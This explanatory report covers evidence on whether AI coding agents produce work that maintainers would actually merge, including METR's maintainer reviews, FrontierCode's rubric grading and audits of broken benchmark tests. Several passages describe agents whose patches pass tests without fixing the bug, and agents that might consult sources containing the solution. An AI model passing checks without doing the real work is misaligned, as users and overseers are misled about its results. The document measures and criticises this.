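The result covers one model in one basic harness, with a single attempt and no feedback from a reviewer. METR thought that better tools, or project-specific instructions with good examples, might have closed much of the gap. METR (2026) later compared its basic harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the specialized coding harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no clear difference in the time horizons of two later models. Early experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown no major improvement either. But automated graders scored those tasks, so better documentation would not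 have raised a harness's score.

### The developer trial since then

Becker and colleagues thought that if agents kept improving at the same pace, AI might soon speed up developers even in the demanding projects they had studied. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

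METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but the estimate for the returning developers is far from the 19% slowdown in the first trial.

METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip ruled AI out. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

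*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a 20% speed-up, though its author deliberately chose assumptions that favor a high figure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed up developers but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the effect reliably.

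Differences in quality also make the second trial harder to interpret. Some developers told METR that their finished work was different when they used AI, for instance in code quality or in the amount of testing and documentation they wrote. If they wrote fewer tests or less documentation with AI, some of the time they saved came from leaving work out.

METR faced a similar problem in its November 2026 review of AI development inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the earlier rate. But METR warned that the benchmark index it used might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

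## Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed SWE-bench

In March 2026, METR repeated the exercise on a larger scale, this time with the projects' maintainers as reviewers. Four maintainers judged 296 AI patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified without being told whether a human or an AI had written each one. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human-written patches.

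The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the figures describe agents that are more than a year old.

### How the review worked

METR recruited the maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality.

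The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. By Willison's count, 44 come from Sphinx, 32 from scikit-learn and 19 from pytest. Django, a web framework, supplies 231, and none of its maintainers took part. The models passed the tests about as often on the 95 issues as on all 500, so the sample wasn't unusually easy or hard for them. Django's maintainers could still be more or less strict than the maintainers who took part.

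The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR removed leftover debugging files, because nobody had told the agents to clean them up, and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers then reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

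Several models had attempted each issue, so a maintainer could see the same issue more than once. METR spread the repeats over separate rounds and found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient in later rounds.

Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR included the 31 only as a check, and in the main analysis it counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject.

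### The golden-patch adjustment

One maintainer may reject a patch that another would accept. To measure this inconsistency, METR mixed in a random half of the golden patches for the 95 issues, 47 in all. The four maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%).

A model whose patches were all as good as merged human work would therefore score about 68% in this review, not 100%. METR divides each model's merge rate by that baseline:

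$\text{adjusted rate} = \dfrac{\text{raw rate}}{0.68}$

A raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Test scores need no adjustment, because every golden patch passes the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the raw merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score. The adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7).

These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If the raw merge rate is $m$, the adjustment adds $m/0.68 - m$, or about $0.47m$. That has to equal the 10.7 points by which the gap shrank, so $m$ is about 23%. The other figures follow, with some rounding:

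| Average over five models | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Patches that maintainers would merge | 23% | 33% |
| Share of test-passing patches that maintainers would merge | 39% | 58% |

So the maintainers rejected about 61% of the test-passing patches, and the adjustment lowers that to about 42%. METR's "roughly half" lies between the two.

### Whether reviewer noise affects human and AI patches alike

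Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer only if all the golden patches are good, maintainers accept good AI patches exactly as often as good human ones, and they never accept a bad patch.

Suppose a share $q$ of the test-passing AI patches are good, and that maintainers accept good patches at rate $a$ and bad ones at rate $b$. The share they accept overall is

$m = qa + (1-q)b$

which rearranges to

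$q = \dfrac{m-b}{a-b}$

When $b$ is zero, this is METR's formula. With $m$ at 39% and $a$ at 68%, it gives 58%, as in the table. If maintainers accept 10% of bad patches, the estimated share of good ones falls to about 51%, and if they accept 20%, it falls to about 40%. Any mistaken approvals therefore make METR's adjustment overstate the agents' share of good patches.

Other errors could make the result too harsh on the AI patches. METR points out that the maintainers might have recognized the golden patches from their own projects' history. A maintainer who remembered merging a patch would probably accept it again, which would make the 68% baseline too high. AI code also has recognizable patterns, and a maintainer who guessed the source might have been stricter with it.

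The maintainers rejected 32% of the golden patches. On average, they rated all the golden patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they put only about 15% of them below 80%, so at least half of the rejected patches were near misses. METR takes this as a sign that the last step to acceptance is partly subjective.

That kind of disagreement could easily get an AI patch rejected for a clumsy variable name. It is much less likely to explain the rejection of a patch that left the bug in place. But the adjustment raises every model's merge rate by the same 47%, whatever was wrong with its rejected patches. It probably overstates the merge rate for models whose patches often don't work and is more accurate for models whose faults are mostly stylistic.

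METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The raw gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so near misses account for about a third of the original gap. After adjusting for how golden patches did on the same standard, METR again found that the models scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

The baseline rests on 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. Across that interval, the adjusted gap would range from about 15 to 29 points. It would disappear only if maintainers accepted as few as 39% of golden patches, well outside the interval. METR also calculated its margins as if each patch were independent, even though the models attempted the same issues and only four people made the decisions.

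The tests may also have rejected good patches. Among the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The true rate may be higher, because the sample wasn't random and OpenAI had found faulty tests in the benchmark. But even if it were 19%, the top of the 95% confidence interval for one case in 27, the raw merge rate would rise by only about 8 percentage points.

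The existence of a gap is therefore much more certain than its size.

### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

The maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection. "Core functionality" meant that the patch didn't fix the issue or had bugs, "breaks other code" meant that it damaged something unrelated, and "code quality" covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards. A patch that both failed to work and was poorly written would normally be counted only under its most serious fault, so code quality problems were probably more common than the number of rejections in that category.

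Some patches had passed every test without fixing the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that basic functional errors made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. A better test could have caught these errors, so those rejections are evidence of weak tests at least as much as of untrained taste. The code quality rejections are better evidence that agents fall short on things tests don't measure.

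The reasons also changed from model to model, as METR describes:

- From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, maintainers accepted many more patches, but they also found more functional faults that the tests had missed.
- From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly moved. Many issues went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code.
- From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main change was better code quality.

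The move to Claude Opus 4 is what one would expect if training rewarded every passing patch equally. The move to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to reconcile with the strong version of the argument, that quality judgment doesn't improve as models get better at passing tests. But Anthropic may have rewarded quality directly by then, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, but 61 of its patches passed the tests, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone choosing between these models by test score would have missed the difference in quality. All five models ran in Epoch AI's harness, so a difference in harness doesn't explain the gap, although the same instructions may suit some models better than others.

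### Whether the gap is growing

METR also drew a straight line through the five models' test scores, plotted by release date, and another through their adjusted merge rates. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. METR calls this weak evidence, and its own breakdowns show why:

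| Patches included | Average gap (points) | How much slower merge rates rose (points a year) | Standard error of that trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Models that were state of the art at release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The average gap is large in every row, but the trend is not stable. Leaving out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that wasn't state of the art at release, cuts the trend by more than half and makes the error three times as large as the estimate. In scikit-learn the trend reverses, with merge rates rising faster than test scores, though that could also be chance. One maintainer judged all the Sphinx patches and another judged all the pytest patches, so the large figure for each project may partly reflect one person's standards.

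METR's error margins for these trends also don't account for the choice of models. Five other models from the same period could have produced a different slope.

A more basic problem with measuring the trend in percentage points is that the gap between the test score and the merge rate can widen even if the quality of passing patches stays the same. Suppose maintainers always merge half of the patches that pass. If the test score rises from 40% to 60%, the merge rate rises from 20% to 30%, and the gap widens from 20 points to 30.

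METR's figures look much like this. The merge rate rose 15.5 points a year more slowly than the test score before the adjustment and 9.6 points more slowly after it. The same algebra implies that test scores rose about 28 points a year and raw merge rates about 13. Relative to their averages, those are increases of 49% and 55% a year. Maintainers were therefore accepting about the same share of passing patches over time, or a slightly growing one.

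The strong reading predicts a constant share, and the weak reading predicts a growing one. With five models and errors this large, the study can't distinguish between them, but it does give a reason not to treat the 9.6 points as evidence that passing patches were getting worse.

### A reanalysis that finds no improvement

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* considers only the merge rates, not the test scores. It describes a possible jump in late 2024 followed by a flat line, and concludes that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year".

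To support this, the author compares three descriptions of the five points: a rising line, a single step, and a constant. The author fits each description to four of the points, uses it to predict the fifth, and repeats this until every point has been left out once. The score is the average squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.

| Description | Squared error | Typical error (points) |
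|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 |
| Single step | 0.0117 | 10.8 |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 |

The last column is the square root of the error, converted to percentage points. The three descriptions differ by less than 1.5 points, which with five models is very little evidence for choosing between them.

The method also puts the rising line at a disadvantage compared with a constant, which has no slope to estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in mid-2024, and the other four models came out between February and September 2025. When the method leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it has to extend the line back about eight months from four closely spaced points, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction.

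The constant function also did better than the step function. Taken literally, that would mean there was no jump after Claude 3.5 Sonnet either, although the author sees one in the chart and METR describes a large increase at that point. Because the test missed the clearest change in the data, it isn't good evidence that there were no smaller ones.

The flat stretch in the data lasts about seven months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The post reaches "over a year" by adding the months up to its publication, for which it has no measurements. The stretch also includes GPT-5, whose weak code quality lowers the end of the line. A merge rate can also stay flat while the underlying work improves, as when Claude Opus 4 turned many failing patches into working ones with poor code.

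The post is right about the narrower claim that METR's data don't establish a steady rise in merge rates during 2025. Entropic Thoughts also concedes that newer models may have improved and that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

### From merge rates to time horizons

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, using Kwa and colleagues' method. SWE-bench gives each task's length only as a range, so METR took the geometric mean of the range's endpoints. A task that should take between 15 minutes and an hour counts as $\sqrt{15 \times 60} = 30$ minutes. For each model, METR then fitted one curve to the test results and another to the maintainers' decisions.

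| Model | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR calls the difference roughly sevenfold. The rounded figures give about six, and rounding could account for the rest. The ratio varies a lot between models, from about 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 20 for GPT-5, so seven isn't a general conversion factor. (One of METR's charts labels the average difference as 27.5 hours, but the horizons in the table give about 27 minutes.)

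These ratios are far larger than the drop in success rates because success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, and their size depends heavily on how steep that decline is. Suppose a hypothetical model passes the tests on 60% of tasks of a certain length, but maintainers accept only 30%. The odds of success fall from 1.5 to about 0.43, a factor of 3.5. If the odds drop by a third each time the task length doubles, a fall that large takes about three doublings, so the horizon becomes roughly eight times shorter. If the odds halve with each doubling, the horizon becomes only 3.5 times shorter.

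SWE-bench tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths to measure that slope well. A two-minute horizon is far below the 30 minutes assigned to a typical task, so METR had to extend the curve beyond most of its data. METR also doesn't mention applying the golden-patch adjustment to the horizons. If it used the raw decisions, some of the drop comes from maintainers who would have rejected good human work too.

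The difference is in the same direction for all five models, which METR considers its most robust finding from the time horizons. METR draws no conclusion about which horizon is growing faster. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, a range METR calls "hard to take seriously", and the result also shifts with small changes to the method.

The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, isn't very worried about gaps of this size. If AI capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold gap closes quickly. A sevenfold gap takes about 2.8 doublings, or between 8 and 17 months. On that assumption, a model released between mid-2026 and early 2027 would do as well by the maintainers' standard as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did by the tests. But the test-based horizon would also have grown by then, so the benchmark would still overstate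 the quality of the patches, even though they had improved.

### How realistic the review was

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while the human-written golden patches were final versions, often produced after review and revision. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often maintainers would accept a person's first draft. For this reason, METR doesn't claim that agents can't produce mergeable work. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems.

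The maintainers worked without continuous integration because the old versions of the repositories no longer supported it. In a real project, a linter would have flagged many formatting faults before anyone read the patch, and an agent could have fixed them. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, but the maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves.

METR also asked the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included its own tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This favored the agents, since nearly every pull request in METR's 2025 pilot had inadequate tests, and maintainers might have rejected more patches in a normal review. Removing the debugging files also helped the agents.

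The age of the issues could have affected the results in either direction. A maintainer may hold an old patch to standards that the project adopted later, or may remember how the project solved the problem. METR adds that standards may change again as agents write and review more code, so a merge rate from 2026 may not mean the same thing a few years later.

The study used one benchmark and one harness. Its runs predate a recent update to Epoch AI's harness and tend to score lower than developers report for their own models. METR guesses that this affects test scores and merge rates about equally.

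No one appears to have repeated the study with newer models. METR's *Notes* page of shorter research updates lists no follow-up on merge rates through mid-November 2026. Cognition's FrontierCode addresses a similar question for later models, and Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports a top score of 13.4% on its hardest tasks, by Claude Opus 4.8. But FrontierCode uses different tasks and a different scoring method, so this score can't show whether the gap on SWE-bench Verified has narrowed.

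## Benchmarks built to score whether code would be merged

METR's maintainers read every patch themselves, so testing a newer model the same way means hiring them again. With FrontierCode, Cognition tries to capture maintainers' judgment once and reuse it. Maintainers write down what they would require before merging a change, and a largely automatic grader applies those criteria to any agent's work.

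### From a maintainer's judgment to a rubric

For version 1.0, released in June 2026, more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on repositories they maintain. Lu and colleagues say each task took over 40 hours. The agent receives a short description of the task along with the project's rules on testing, linting and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because Cognition expects the agent to work out the rest from the codebase, as a human contributor would.

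The maintainer gives each criterion in the rubric a weight and marks it as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers include correctness, but also matters such as performance and scope. Non-blockers, such as readability, affect the score but wouldn't stop a merge. If a patch meets every blocker, its score is

$S = \dfrac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. If the patch misses any blocker, $S$ is zero.

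The grader checks the criteria in several ways:

- Tests and commands. It runs hidden tests, as SWE-bench does, and the project's own build and lint commands.
- Reverse tests. It runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they have to fail. A test that passes on the broken code can't have detected the bug.
- Scope limits. It checks which files the patch touches and how many lines it changes. A model can also check that the changes stay within, say, one function.
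- Adapted tests. A model rewrites small parts of the hidden tests, or of the application, to fit the names and wording the agent chose. The tests then run as usual.
- Model review. For qualities such as readability, a model reads the patch against a written question, and the patch meets the criterion if the model's score is high enough.

As an invented example, here is a rubric for the `read_table` issue, applied to the catch-all patch and to a narrower one that duplicates an existing helper:

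| Criterion | Kind | Weight | Catch-all patch | Narrow patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file gives an empty table | Blocker | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Damaged file still gives an error | Blocker | 3 | No | Yes |
| Agent's test fails on the old code | Blocker | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the library's existing helper | Non-blocker | 1 | No | No |
| Documentation describes the change | Non-blocker | 1 | Yes | Yes |
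| Score | | | 0% | 90% |

Without the blocker rule, the catch-all patch would get 60%.

Passing the reverse check is weak evidence that a test is good when the task is to add a new function. Any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there yet. Adapted tests let a correct patch pass even if it words a warning differently, but a model has to decide which differences are superficial, and model judges make mistakes.

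Before Cognition accepts a task, it checks whether bad solutions can pass and whether good ones can fail. The task's author tries to get a passing score with a lazy or deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the rubric rejects it. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores distinguish between them.

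### Two ways to print the same warning

The `LOG_WARNING` task mentioned earlier comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. The new function is a helper that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, the stream that programs use for error messages. Claude Opus 4.8 went wrong on the warnings that run over several lines:

```cpp
// What the rubric requires
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
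              << "Second line\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error, so the user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changed where the helper writes, the second version would split each warning between two places. The person making that change would have little reason to look for lines that bypass the helper, because a helper is meant to control every warning from one place.

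The agent's version is partly defensible. According to the task, warnings always go to standard error, so changing the stream would contradict the maintainer's current wishes. The agent also couldn't call the helper separately for each line without repeating the prefix. In a real review, the maintainer could ask for the fix in one sentence and have it a minute later.

The objection seems sound. The task description asks the agent to "encapsulate" all warning logs, and a warning that is half inside the helper isn't encapsulated, so this is more than a preference about layout. Making the criterion a blocker is harder to defend, since the patch then gets the same zero as one that doesn't compile. Another maintainer might reasonably have made it a non-blocker.

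Lu and colleagues don't report whether a second maintainer, working independently, would have chosen the same blockers. A more experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review each task, but they start from its author's rubric. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged, which is a reason to expect disagreement.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) limits its benchmark, SWE-CC, to mandatory rules that a project has written in its contribution documents and that a checker can verify by opening a file or some other record of the run. This leaves much less room for personal taste. But the benchmark would probably miss the `LOG_WARNING` fault, because few projects would write a general rule about something so specific.

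### What the low scores in version 1.0 mean

Cognition grouped the 150 tasks into three nested sets. Diamond contains the 50 hardest, Main the 100 hardest, and Extended all 150.

| Set | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond (50 tasks) | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Main (100 tasks) | 34.3% | 16% |
| Extended (150 tasks) | 51.8% | 37% |

In the post, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three sets, and Kimi K2.6 was the best open-source model. GPT-5.5 came second on Diamond with 6.3%.

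Because the task sets are nested, scores on the easier tasks can be estimated. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 34.3% on 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies about 55% on the other 50. The same calculation for the 50 easiest tasks in Extended gives about 87% for Opus 4.8 and 79% for Kimi K2.6. These estimates are approximate because Cognition may have used a different reasoning setting for each set. The headline figure of 13.4% is therefore low largely because it covers only the hardest tasks. On the easiest third of tasks, both models usually met standards that covered scope and tests as well as behavior.

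The low score also doesn't mean that the other 87% of patches worked but were badly written. Digital Applied (2026) reports both pass rates and scores on Diamond, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. A patch passes if it meets every blocker. Since all other patches score zero, dividing the score by the pass rate gives the average score of the patches that passed:

| Model | Pass rate | Score | Average score of passing patches |
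|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30.2% | 29.3% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.5% | 13.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.4% | 5.7% | 89% |

Patches that met the blockers lost very few points on anything else, so the blockers account for nearly all of the difference between models. Because Lu and colleagues don't say how many of the failed blockers concerned correctness, readers can't tell from a low score whether agents lack quality judgment or just found the tasks hard.

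*sudo L7* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can act like staff engineers, who take responsibility for a problem rather than just solving one that somebody else has defined. More than half of the criteria an agent must meet concern something other than functional correctness. The strongest agents pass only about half of their attempts. The benchmark records a separate verdict for each criterion, so a reader who disagrees with a required criterion can rescore the results without it.

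*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) measures how much its two strictest rules lower scores. A failed "blocker" caps a run's score, and a failed "gate" reduces it to zero. Of 3,495 runs, 7.8% were capped and 2.3% got zero because of a gate. Dropping both rules would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score by 3.7 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 2.9, without changing the ranking. The rules affect scores on individual tasks much more. On one task, canceling jobs in the task-queue library Asynq, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

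### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

In version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on Main and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3%. These scores are not directly comparable with Claude Opus 4.8's 34.3%, because the rules changed along with the models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the new version reports only Main and Extended, without Diamond. It also gives a run zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution, though it still allows ordinary internet use. That rule matters for any benchmark based on public repositories, since the finished code may be online.

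LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists 18 models, with scores from 31.8% to 54.6%. No model scores higher than Claude Opus 5.5. Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, released in late October 2026.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes larger tasks and stricter grading. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and there are 43% more blocking criteria. The tasks come from 55% more repositories and now include security patches and performance work. The post gives scores on both versions for eight models:

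| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

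Scores dropped because version 2.0 is harder, not because agents got worse. The gap between models also depends on the benchmark, with the eight scores spanning about 11 points on version 1.1 and about 28 on version 2.0. A buyer looking only at the older version could reasonably have treated most of these models as interchangeable.

The drop in the same table doesn't show that quality matters more in longer tasks, because the tasks also became more varied and more strictly graded as they became larger.

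Cognition says that "thoroughness" criteria are central to the new version. These are requirements the prompt doesn't state but an agent should be able to infer. For instance, the prompt may report a bug in one part of the code when a similar part nearby has the same bug, and a thorough agent fixes both. Such criteria test whether the code works, but meeting them also requires the agent to decide for itself how much work the request implies.

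### More reasoning does not always help

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do. In version 1.0, Cognition ran each model five times at every setting and reported the average score from its best setting.

More effort didn't always give a better score. LLM Reference lists Claude Opus 5.5's 54.6% at medium effort, and if Cognition followed its usual procedure, the higher settings did no better. GPT-5.5's Diamond score was 6.3% at its best setting, but Digital Applied gives 5.7% at "xhigh", a very high setting. That 0.6-point difference could easily be chance, because with 50 tasks and five runs of each, it equals one and a half fully successful runs out of 250.

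These scores show that longer thinking doesn't reliably make an agent's work mergeable. An agent that thinks for longer might make more changes and break a scope limit, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

Picking the best setting also inflates the scores slightly. On Main, random variation between runs could shift an average by about 2 points. If four settings were equally good and each varied by that much, the best of the four would score about 2 points too high on average. The 1.3-point difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on version 1.1 is therefore too small to rank them.

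### Cognition's interest in the result

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and enters its own model in a benchmark that it designs and grades. It also has a commercial reason to argue that existing benchmarks miss what matters in real software work.

The table isn't good evidence that Cognition favored its own model, SWE-2, though SWE-2's results give some reason for caution. It ranked third of the eight models on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0. Cognition has used code-quality rubrics in training, and a model trained on similar criteria might do better on the older tasks than on new ones. But Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by about as much, and Cognition published the comparison even though it made SWE-2 look worse.

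The claim about accuracy is weaker. The 1.0 post says at the top that FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, but further down it claims 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". The second claim is broader because it includes false negatives as well as false positives and covers more than one rival.

Suppose another benchmark wrongly accepts ten patches and wrongly rejects ten. Cutting false positives by 81% would leave about two wrongly accepted patches, but the number of wrongly rejected ones could stay at ten or rise. Cutting all errors by 81% would leave about four errors in total. A stricter rubric can easily cut false positives by that much without cutting all errors by that much. Cognition based the 81% figure on its own analysis of agents' runs, and the text of the post doesn't explain how it decided which patches were really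 good.

The reference solutions also complicate the claim to measure what maintainers would merge. In version 2.0, the reference differs from the change that the project actually merged in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. Some of these differences arose because careful checking often found edge cases that the merged code missed. In one case an agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project. These corrections probably make the grading more accurate, but they also suggest that some code that maintainers merged would fail FrontierCode's rubric. Cognition could measure how much by grading the original pull requests, as METR did when it included golden patches in its review, but the 1.0 post includes no such baseline.

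### Tests that reject good work

FrontierCode's main complaint about older benchmarks is that they accept bad patches. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found that they also reject many good ones.

In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Because OpenAI chose tasks that models failed, the audit was well suited to finding these false negatives but poorly suited to finding false positives, where tests accept incorrect solutions.

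OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that experts wrote a list of requirements for each task and checked the tests, which should have prevented many of these problems. But OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review put the number at 249. The faults were of four kinds:

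- Tests that demand a particular implementation the prompt never mentions.
- Prompts that leave out a requirement the agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Prompts that point the agent toward the wrong behavior.
- Tests that check too little, so incomplete work can pass.

Only the last kind of fault clearly favors the agent. Engineers named it as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the investigating agents did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include bad patches that pass.

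Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks weren't broken, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken ones. Weak tests can explain some of these passes. In others, the model may have guessed the hidden requirement or seen the original code in training. A SWE-Bench Pro score can therefore reflect both bad work that passed and good work that failed.

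OpenAI also has an interest in these benchmarks, since its models compete on them. But it recommends that experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing models, and FrontierCode largely fits that description.

OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests enforce a requirement that the agent couldn't reasonably infer. Of the four faults, this one is especially relevant to FrontierCode, because Cognition deliberately leaves requirements out of its short prompts and marks agents down for not inferring them. Whether a criterion tests thoroughness fairly depends on how much the codebase reveals, and experts can disagree about that. OpenAI had five engineers read each suspicious SWE-Bench Pro task to decide. Outsiders can't audit FrontierCode this way because Cognition keeps its tasks private to prevent models from training on them.

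## Expert verdicts on agent work outside software patches

Most professional work, such as drawing a floor plan or forecasting sales, has no test suite, so researchers who want to know whether an agent's version is good enough have to ask people who do that work. Experts judged agents' work in three recent studies. In one, they rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's about three quarters of the time. In another, they accepted about one project in six, and in the third they rejected everything.

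These results show how good the agents' work is, but none shows how far an automated check would have overstated its quality. To measure that gap, researchers need an automated score and an expert verdict on the same work. METR had both when maintainers reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. If experts accept 16% of an agent's projects and no automated check was run, the other 84% might have passed every sensible check or failed them all.

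### Who judged what

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average and based the tasks on their own jobs. Each task takes an expert about seven hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives the example of an accounting task about the profit and loss of a music tour. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared unlabeled deliverables from a person and from AI models, often spending more than an hour on each comparison. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

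*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D modeling, architecture, animation and audio, and took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took under 11.5. Three evaluators see the client's brief, the freelancer's deliverable and the AI's, and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried a rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

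In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was whether personality traits in a language model can be measured and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

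| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
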